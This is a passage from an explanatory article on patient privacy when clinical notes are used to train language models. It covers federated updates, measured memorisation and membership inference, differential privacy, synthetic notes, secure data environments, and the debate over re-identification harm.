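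The review gives neither the size of those models nor the amount of text behind each update, both of which greatly affect how easily text can be recovered. An update from one training step on one sentence depends on that sentence alone. In an ordinary round of federated averaging, a hospital takes many steps on many notes and sends only the total change. This mixes the notes' contributions together, so recovering any one note should be much harder. An adapter also gives an attacker far fewer numbers to work with than a whole model. Neither protection is guaranteed to work, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone might reconstruct training data from Fed-MedLoRA's adapters.

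A dishonest coordinator running the server can also alter the model it sends out so that the hospitals' updates reveal more, according to Aroua and colleagues. Encryption, where hospitals use it, keeps the coordinator from reading individual updates.

### What a finished model has stored

Suppose Ellen Marsh's note was in the training data. If someone types her name and age and the model continues with her school, her pneumonia and her daughter's name, it has memorised her note. If the model can't repeat the note but predicts its text unusually well, an attacker who already has a copy can work out that she was in the data, which is called membership inference. This reveals little about her if the data came from a general hospital, but a lot if they came from an addiction clinic.

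Both differ from useful learning. A model may correctly estimate that Mrs Marsh, who is 71 and has pneumonia, has a high risk of readmission. She might dislike the prediction, but the model would have made it without her record, because it learned the pattern from thousands of people.

The best measurements of memorisation come from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), by the Yale group that also built Fed-MedLoRA. The group fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the records of 10,000 inpatients to suggest diagnoses. They then gave the model the opening of each record and counted how often its response contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original text.

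| Length of the opening | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

In the middle column, a model that had never seen the records still matched 7% of them when given a long enough opening, because some hospital text is so standard that any good model can guess it. Only the rest of the increase comes from training. An attacker would also need the opening of the real record, so they would usually be someone who already has part of it.

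Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model produced 3,192 identifiers that the Yale researchers confirmed in the source notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. They had deliberately left the identifiers in the training notes to see what the model would reveal, so the count overstates the risk for a hospital that cleans its notes first. But cleaning would not have removed everything. In 200 responses they read by hand, the researchers found 98 sensitive details outside the usual list of identifiers, such as alcohol problems and a father's death, and 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed.

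Models trained on de-identified notes also memorise text. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on MIMIC-III, reproduced 30 consecutive tokens for 15.3% of the MIMIC-III samples when given a 50-token opening. Llama 2, the general model it started from, did so for 0.1%. Because the MIMIC-III notes were already de-identified, the harm depends on what the de-identification software missed and how recognisable the patient's story is.

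Not all memorisation is bad. Li and colleagues want a medical model to remember drug instructions and clinical guidelines accurately, and they class much of the other memorised text as harmless boilerplate. In one sample of 400 passages that a model had memorised from guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer.

Stopping training early reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. In one of the Yale models, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. By the tenth pass, accuracy had declined and the model repeated 11.6% of passages, up from 7.5% at the seventh. Further training for another task doesn't reliably remove memorised text either. When the team fine-tuned a model that had memorised clinical guidelines, the overlap between what it could repeat before and after was as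 high as 87%.

Results on membership inference differ widely. Aroua and colleagues cite an attack with an AUROC of about 90% on small fine-tuned models, and a large evaluation in which attacks on big pretrained models did barely better than guessing. They attribute the difference to the size and variety of the training data. Most hospitals can afford to fine-tune a model on a few thousand of their own notes, which is closer to the first case.

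Epic stated in March 2026 that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can query it without being able to extract patient data. The first claim is believable, since Curiosity has no names in its vocabulary and its rough time tokens blur the gaps between a mother's deliveries. Epic published no test results with its claim that patient data can't be extracted. A simulated history could still match one real patient's rare sequence of illnesses. The largest of the first Curiosity models was also trained on its records in repeated passes, and at Yale memorisation increased with the number of passes.

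### Differential privacy

Testing can show that a model leaks, but it can't show that no cleverer attack would succeed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one patient's records, and any set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy guarantees that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without a given patient's records. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 1, including her records makes any outcome at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the data can then be at most 73% sure after studying the model. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%, and at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which gives very little protection.

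The δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. With a million patients, a δ of 0.00001 would, in the worst case, permit the complete exposure of about ten of them, so larger datasets need a smaller δ.

Developers enforce the limit during training by capping how far any one patient's records can move the model's weights, then adding enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. When each training step includes thousands of patients, the noise is small compared with the patterns their records share, but with only ten patients it hides those patterns too. This kind of privacy therefore reduces accuracy less for a large group of hospitals than for one small hospital. It also limits what a model can learn from a handful of people with a rare disease, the patients whom supporters of pooling most want to help.

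A differential privacy guarantee has to cover all of a patient's records, not just a single note. Suppose a developer guarantees ε = 1 for each note, and Mrs Marsh has 20 notes. The guarantee for all her notes together can weaken to ε = 20, which gives her no meaningful protection because it lets her notes change the probability of a model output by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. Chronically ill patients would lose the most protection because they have the most notes. Even a guarantee for each patient is incomplete, because a newborn's notes also describe the mother and would remain if her records were removed.

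There is little evidence on how much this reduces accuracy for clinical text. In *Fed-XLM-R*, Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort messages into anxiety, depression or neither, and added noise only to a small adapter with 0.87% of the weights. At ε = 1 the model retained 96% of its accuracy, scoring 92.3%. They also planted made-up phrases in the training text and found that the noise prevented anyone from extracting them. But the ten sites were simulated, the text came from a public benchmark rather than patients' notes, and the privacy guarantee covers each message rather than each person. Sorting messages into three groups is also far easier than summarising a hospital stay. Aroua and colleagues conclude from their wider review that strong protection often substantially reduces clinical performance.

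Fed-MedLoRA's noise test used notes, but it carries no formal privacy guarantee. Li and colleagues added random noise to the adapters before the sites sent them. Information extraction scores hardly changed at a noise level of 0.001 and dropped modestly at 0.005. At 0.01, F1 fell by about 5%. The team reports no ε, and calculating one from these noise levels would require a cap on how much one patient's notes can change the adapter. The paper leaves site-level differential privacy to future work. The test shows how much noise the task tolerates, but a hospital's lawyer could not use it as proof of protection.

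Some researchers apply the noise to the text itself. *DP-IPI* (2026) describes a method for rewriting indirect identifiers in clinical notes, and uses a language model to count how many of the original personal details remain. A low count is encouraging, but this is a weaker test than having an agent try to identify patients with a search engine.

### Synthetic notes

A hospital can also share synthetic notes, which describe patients who don't exist. One way to make them is to train a language model on real notes and have it write new ones. Another is to describe a fictional case to a general-purpose model and ask for a discharge summary. Ford and colleagues think synthetic notes are mainly useful for building software. A team can develop its program on them and then send it to the hospital to run on the real notes, so no outsider has to read the real notes.

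Good synthetic notes keep the layout, vocabulary and abbreviations of the originals, and the common combinations of illness and treatment. They are weakest on anything unusual. For example, a clinical model can't learn about a rare drug reaction from synthetic notes if none of them include it. Ford and colleagues make the approach conditional on the synthetic data matching and covering all the properties of the real data, which is a demanding condition.

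A generator of synthetic notes can memorise any real notes it was trained on, so some of its fictional patients may describe real people. The risk is highest for rare diseases. A generator trained on notes from 80 patients with a disease has few examples to combine, so a detailed new case may closely resemble a real one, and a vague case is of little use. Checking the output for copies helps, but the software detects only passages that closely resemble the source.

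In principle, training the generator with differential privacy limits what its synthetic notes can reveal about any one patient, because anything made from a differentially private model has the same guarantee. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues examine this approach for clinical notes in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*. The drawback is again the noise added during training, which degrades rare cases first. A general-purpose model that was never given the hospital's records can't reveal them, but its notes will reflect what it learned from public text about how doctors write, and a model trained on those notes may do no better than the general-purpose model that wrote them.

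### Keeping the notes inside

These defences all try to make notes or models safe to hand over, while a secure data environment avoids handing them over. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library, where approved readers use the books on the premises and staff check what they take out. Researchers can't bring in an electoral register to match against the records. They also can't run a web-searching agent on the notes, which was the attack that worked best in Wen and Li's tests.

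The London trust with the 98% recall figure has run such a system since 2007–2008, for a mental health service covering about 1.3 million people. A patient-led committee reviews every application. Researchers have built more than 100 language-processing programs there and published over 300 papers, so the restrictions have not prevented useful work on notes.

Ford and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the chance that software misses an identifier, the chance that an attacker recognises it as real among the invented ones, and the chance that the attacker gains access to the notes. They put the first at 1% to 3% and the others close to zero. If the three were 2%, 1% and 0.1%, the product would be 2 in 10 million. The calculation leaves out patients such as a mother of three whose dates are deliberately kept in the record and whom an approved researcher might recognise. It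 also uses a single probability of a miss, although a long note can contain dozens of identifiers. But the low chance of an attacker gaining access would keep the risk low even if the other two were much higher.

A trained model is harder to check than a table of results. Before releasing one, staff would have to attack it themselves, as the Yale team did, and decide how much repetition to tolerate.

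### Possible identification and likely harm

An attacker who can identify a patient from de-identified records may have no reason to, because someone who wants to blackmail patients can more easily steal records that still have names on them. Ford and colleagues found no known case of a patient being identified or harmed through shared health data in the UK. They also found none from MIMIC-III, though thousands of researchers had the chance to misuse it over many years. They cite an American study of 2019 to 2021 that found no instance of re-identification or harm to a patient, in a period when hackers and careless staff exposed more than 90 million health records.

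That evidence leaves out harms that go undetected. A woman who loses a job offer because an employer recognised her in a dataset will probably never learn the reason, so her case won't be counted. The review that Ford and colleagues rely on also found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. In the only attack where the data met a recognised de-identification standard, the success rate was 0.013%. All of this evidence predates cheap AI agents that can search the web for thousands of patients in a night.

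When harm does happen, it can be serious. Ford and colleagues list stigma, trouble with employers or insurers, and families learning of a patient's sexual or reproductive history. People from minorities are easier to pick out of a dataset and often have more to lose, so a hospital that considers only the average patient will underestimate the risk it is asking them to take.

Ford and colleagues judge the risk from de-identified notes in a secure environment to be very low, and want hospitals to make such notes routinely available. They also consider the harm of leaving notes unused, especially in mental health, where coded records contain so little information that research depends on the text. One patient representative called the neglect of notes an "atrocious waste". A citizens' jury also supported sharing, as long as the health service told the public how and when it used their notes.

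Jiang and colleagues regard even a low chance of being identified as a serious breach of trust for a patient with a rare history or a marginalised identity. They also object to treating de-identified notes as something to trade. They don't propose an acceptable level of risk, because they think statistics can't determine one.

The two groups are partly considering different situations. The NYU attack assumes an outsider has both the notes and a list of patients, and Ford and colleagues would keep both from outsiders. A hospital also can't take back published notes, or the published weights of a model that has memorised them, when better attacks are developed, whereas the operator of a secure environment can withdraw access the same day. The two groups hardly differ on telling patients. Jiang and colleagues are most troubled by risks that patients don't know about, and the patients whom Ford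 and colleagues cite made openness a condition of their support.
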